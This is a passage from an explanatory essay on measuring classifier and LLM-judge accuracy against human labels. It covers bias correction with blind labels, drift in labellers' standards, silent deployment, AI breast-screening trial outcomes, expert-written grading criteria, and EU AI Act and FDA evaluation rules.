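Suppose a classifier flags 16% of 100,000 new comments. Moderators label a separate random sample of 1,000 without seeing the classifier's flags, and they call 100 toxic. The classifier flags 150 of the same sample, 75 of them correctly, as in the first table of the introduction. It therefore overstates toxicity by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the new comments is 16% minus five points, or 11%.

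The table compares this with other ways of using the same data. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Method | Estimated share toxic | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 16% | ±0.2 |
| 1,000 blind labels alone | 10% | ±1.9 |
| Classifier corrected with blind labels | 11% | ±1.9 |
| The same, giving the classifier less weight | 10.5% | ±1.5 |
| Classifier corrected with assisted labels, 90% adoption | 15.5% | ±0.7 |

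The classifier's own margin of error is tiny because it labelled so many comments, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the five-point bias. The basic correction removes the bias, but the classifier makes too many mistakes for the result to be more precise than an estimate from the moderators' labels alone. A later version of the method multiplies the machine labels by a weight, here about 0.47, chosen to minimize the margin. With the best weight, the result should never be less precise than using the moderators' labels alone.

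The last row shows why moderators have to label comments without seeing the classifier's outputs. If they copy 90% of those outputs, they appear to disagree with the classifier on ten comments instead of 100, and the measured bias falls from five points to half a point. Prediction-powered inference corrects the classifier towards whatever standard the labellers use, so the corrected estimate ends up close to the uncorrected one, with a margin of error narrower than any valid method could achieve.

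The method saves more human labels when machine and human labels correlate more closely. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two. In the example the squared correlation is 0.31, so about 690 blind labels used with the classifier would be as informative as 1,000 used alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides similar formulas for choosing the number of human ratings before a study begins.

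In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. When they used one language-model judge by itself to measure the gap between two translation systems, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

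These methods save the fewest human labels where evaluators would most like to save them, when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that no unbiased method of this kind can then cut the human labels needed by more than half. The proof covers yes/no scores on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. In their experiments, the reduction was usually less than half, and exceeded half only when a strong model judged much weaker ones.

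They also showed that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that matches the true scores 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models usually differ by a few.

An AI judge can be less noisy than people and still consistently prefer the wrong system, and collecting more of its labels doesn't remove that bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges on 23 pairs of AI systems where people clearly preferred one system. Two judges needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce that preference on 22 of the pairs, while people needed 50 or more votes on eight pairs. The other three judges failed to reproduce it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs at every sample size tested.

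A panel of models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items, and their errors overlapped so much that they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. An average correlation of 0.44 between their errors is enough to produce that figure. The two-judge estimate applies to one panel and one dataset, but the panel did no better than its best member on any of the datasets in the study.

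### Relabelling old items

A blind sample cannot detect a shift in the moderators' standard, like the one in the earlier illustration where both boundaries settled at 60. A team can detect this drift by keeping a fixed set of old items, mixing them, unmarked, into the ordinary queue every few months with the scores hidden, and comparing the new labels with the originals.

People also change their minds at random, so the team should look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose moderators relabel 400 old comments and change 50 labels. If the changes were random and equally likely in either direction, about 25 labels, give or take seven, would move from toxic to acceptable. If 40 move that way and only ten move the other way, the moderators' standard has almost certainly loosened. Comments close to the boundary make the test more sensitive, because moderators are unlikely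 to relabel a clear case such as a death threat.

This kind of drift can have causes other than the classifier. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* shows that reading new material can be enough to change people's standards, even without suggested labels. A loosened standard may therefore come from experience, a new colleague's views or the classifier.

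A comparison group can help separate these causes. If a few moderators never see the scores but handle the same comments and attend the same training, their judgments should drift for much the same reasons as their colleagues' judgments, except for the scores. The group has to stay separate for months, which is awkward in a small team, and its members may still pick up the classifier's boundary from colleagues who use it.

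Because of criteria drift, early labels in a test set may follow a different standard from late ones, even within one week. A team building a test set can start with a practice batch, write down the criteria it settles on, and relabel the practice items before using any of them. The team should record the test set's date, the version of the guidelines its labellers followed, and which classifier outputs they had seen, whether for those items or in their normal work. Anyone who later runs a new model on the set can then tell which standard its score is measured against.

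Old test sets can't show how a classifier performs now. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. No one retrained or adjusted the systems during the study, and their performance declined from its pre-deployment level. Calibration usually worsened before the systems got noticeably worse at ranking patients by risk. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in how and when staff recorded data than with changes in the patients.

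Outcomes reached the records slowly, so missing or delayed inputs gave earlier warning of trouble. The study was observational and could not isolate the systems' own effect on the data, but it supports testing on fresh cases at regular intervals, alongside a fixed, dated set. Evaluators can use the fixed set to check whether people or the software have changed, and the fresh cases to check whether the software still suits the cases it receives.

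### Running the classifier in silence

Silent deployment means running a classifier on live cases without showing anyone its outputs. A hospital might record a sepsis model's predictions for three months while doctors work as usual, then compare the predictions with what happened. The model cannot have changed the doctors' decisions, the patients' treatment or the recorded diagnoses. The test also exposes practical faults, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the model needs it.

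Testing a model on stored cases from before its introduction offers the same independence more cheaply. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with human readers on 115,973 screening cases from five services. The AI detected cancer in 9.33 of every 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader, but it would have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% compared with 5.5%). Stored cases do not reveal faults in the live flow of data, and neither method shows how readers would act on the AI's advice.

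Once a classifier is in use and people see its outputs, its owner can still collect blind labels by withholding some outputs at random. A site that handles 10,000 comments a week and hides the score on 5% of them collects 500 blind labels a week from its usual moderators under normal working conditions. Because the comments are chosen at random, any systematic difference between these labels and those made with scores visible is an effect of showing the scores. Lenders can similarly approve a random few applicants whom a scorecard would reject, though this supplies outcomes instead of labels.

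The main objection is ethical, because withholding a working system's warnings harms people. In the invented sepsis example, alerts prevented 40 cases per 1,000 patients, so hiding them for a random 5% would lead to about two extra cases per 1,000. Hospitals accept such harm in randomised trials when doctors don't know which option is better, with ethics committee approval and rules for stopping early. That justification weakens as evidence of benefit builds up. But if hospitals never withhold alerts, they may never find out whether the model still works, and a model that has begun to fail unnoticed may harm far more than 5% of patients.

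Some designs reduce the harm. Moderators can record their own answer before seeing the score, so every comment still benefits from both, although a sepsis alert may be too urgent for any delay. A hospital can withhold only the outputs near the cut-off, where the model's advice is least certain, but it then learns little about the model's confident errors. It can also introduce the model in some wards first and compare them with the wards still waiting.

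Comparing cases where the classifier's output is withheld with ordinary cases measures the classifier's value to people who are used to having it. It does not show how people would perform if the classifier had never existed, because staff who have come to rely on it may have lost skill, or may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The screen should therefore show that the output is hidden, so that nobody reads a blank space as a clean result, though this would not restore any lost skill.

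### When expert labels are a poor test

Human labels can be poor even when they are protected from a classifier's influence. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a major US hospital evaluating five AI tools for medical diagnosis. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice.

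To find an explanation, the managers began to ask how the experts had produced the labels. A label records the expert's conclusion, which the researchers call "know-what". But many of the judgements were uncertain, and the labels leave out the practical methods, or "know-how", that experts normally use to handle uncertainty. For example, a radiologist with a doubtful scan might look at the patient's earlier images or ask a colleague, but someone labelling a test set often has only the scan and a list of categories.

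The study followed one hospital and five tools, so it cannot show how often expert labels fail in this way. But the managers learned more about each tool's risks and benefits from examining the labels than from the accuracy figures. A buyer can also examine the labels by asking who labelled the test cases, what information they had, how often they disagreed, and whether later events proved them right.

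### Outcomes that the classifier does not define

Later events can settle some questions that labels leave open. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

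| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed between two rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls their rate a key indicator of a programme's quality. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

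The first measure looks more impressive, but the interval cancer rate is more independent of the AI. A cancer counts as detected at screening only if it first looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate. Laboratory tests, not the AI, then determine whether it is cancer, but the AI helped decide which women got those tests. An interval cancer comes to light after screening has missed it, often because of symptoms, and can be found without the AI flagging it.

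The difference matters because screening sometimes finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, which is called overdiagnosis. Estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Each such cancer counts as a success for the programme and raises the share detected, although the woman gains nothing from the diagnosis.

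The published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 339 cancers and was followed by about 82 interval cancers, compared with roughly 262 and 93 without AI. If the number of interval cancers with AI had also been 93, the share of cancers detected would still have risen from 74% to about 78%. More than half of the improvement could therefore have occurred without preventing any interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, and others may have been dangerous but too slow to appear within the two years.

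Other results favour the AI. Women screened with it had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though the trial did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and found that it did not. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show that AI lowered the rate.

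Independent evidence is hard to get here because interval cancers are rare. To have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of the size observed, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group and at least two years of follow-up, by which time the software might be out of date. Breast cancer deaths would be an even better measure, but using them would require more women and longer follow-up.

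An outcome can also be independent of a classifier without being relevant to the concept the classifier is meant to measure. A website could record whether people left a discussion after a toxic comment, but some people stay to argue and others leave for unrelated reasons. Where no outcome matches the concept well, human judgement has to remain the standard, and evaluators still have to decide which part of the judgement to leave to people.

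### People write the criteria

People can decide what matters in an answer and have a model look for it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype that evaluates AI-written answers this way. A "nugget" is one piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. An expert reads sample answers in random order, without knowing which systems wrote them, and highlights useful passages or makes notes. In one example, the expert notes that the popularity of avocados has increased crime in Mexico.

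A language model then turns the note into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime, and the expert can edit the wording. The expert marks the nugget as something answers must have, should have or should avoid. The model searches every answer for it and records a grade with supporting quotations. Anyone who disputes a system's score can trace it to a particular nugget and check the expert's decision and the model's match.

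This avoids the anchoring and fatigue described earlier. It also saves expert time, since one set of nuggets can be used to grade any number of systems. A moderation team could similarly decide that an insult to a religious group breaks the rules unless the author quotes it to condemn it, and then have a model judge separately, for every post, whether it contains such an insult and whether the author is quoting the insult to condemn it.

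The model can still influence the criteria in this arrangement. Before finalising a nugget, the expert sees which passages the model would match to it and can reword it if the results look wrong. This catches ambiguous wording early. But it may also lead the expert to drop a subtle requirement because the model cannot recognise it, as a policy team might drop sarcasm from a rule. Later, the expert compares the systems' ranking with their own impression and can adjust the weights. If they keep adjusting until the ranking looks right, the evaluation only records their impression.

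Experts who start from the systems' answers may also overlook information that every system left out. Asking them to list some requirements before they read any answers would help. The matching also needs to be checked. A blind sample suits this well, because judging whether an answer mentions crime linked to avocados is much easier than judging how good the answer is. Dietz describes the tool and its design but reports no experiment, so we don't yet know how much circularity the tool removes in practice.

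### What the EU and the FDA require

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention feedback loops by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk AI systems that keep learning once they are on the market or in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

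The duty does not yet apply. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the law postponed the obligations in the part of the Act that contains Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

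The rule leaves out many of the classifiers discussed so far. It does not cover locked tools, which do not continue to learn even if their users do, or content moderation, which is not one of the listed fields. Article 15 also refers to inputs for future operations but not to the labels used to test a system. Article 10 partly fills that gap by requiring developers to examine their training and test data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

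It is still unclear what will count as an appropriate measure. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness the Article requires as resilience against disruptions to performance. A circular evaluation could be hard to recognise as a disruption because it raises measured performance.

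The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests is older and not legally binding, but it deals with the evaluation itself. It calls for a reference standard that does not use the new test's result. It also warns against discrepant resolution, in which researchers compare a new test with an imperfect standard, re-examine only the cases where the two disagree, and then recalculate the test's performance with the revised answers.

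The practice can raise the new test's score but never lower it. In the earlier example, a model that was right 80% of the time agreed with blind moderators on 740 of 1,000 comments. If an adjudicator settled the other 260 by tossing a coin, about 130 would be decided in the model's favor, and its score would rise from 74% to 87%. Even a perfect adjudicator would give it 82%, two points too high, because the adjudicator would not review the 20 comments on which the model and the moderators had made the same mistake. To find such shared mistakes, the adjudicator would also have to re-examine a random sample of the comments on which the two agreed.
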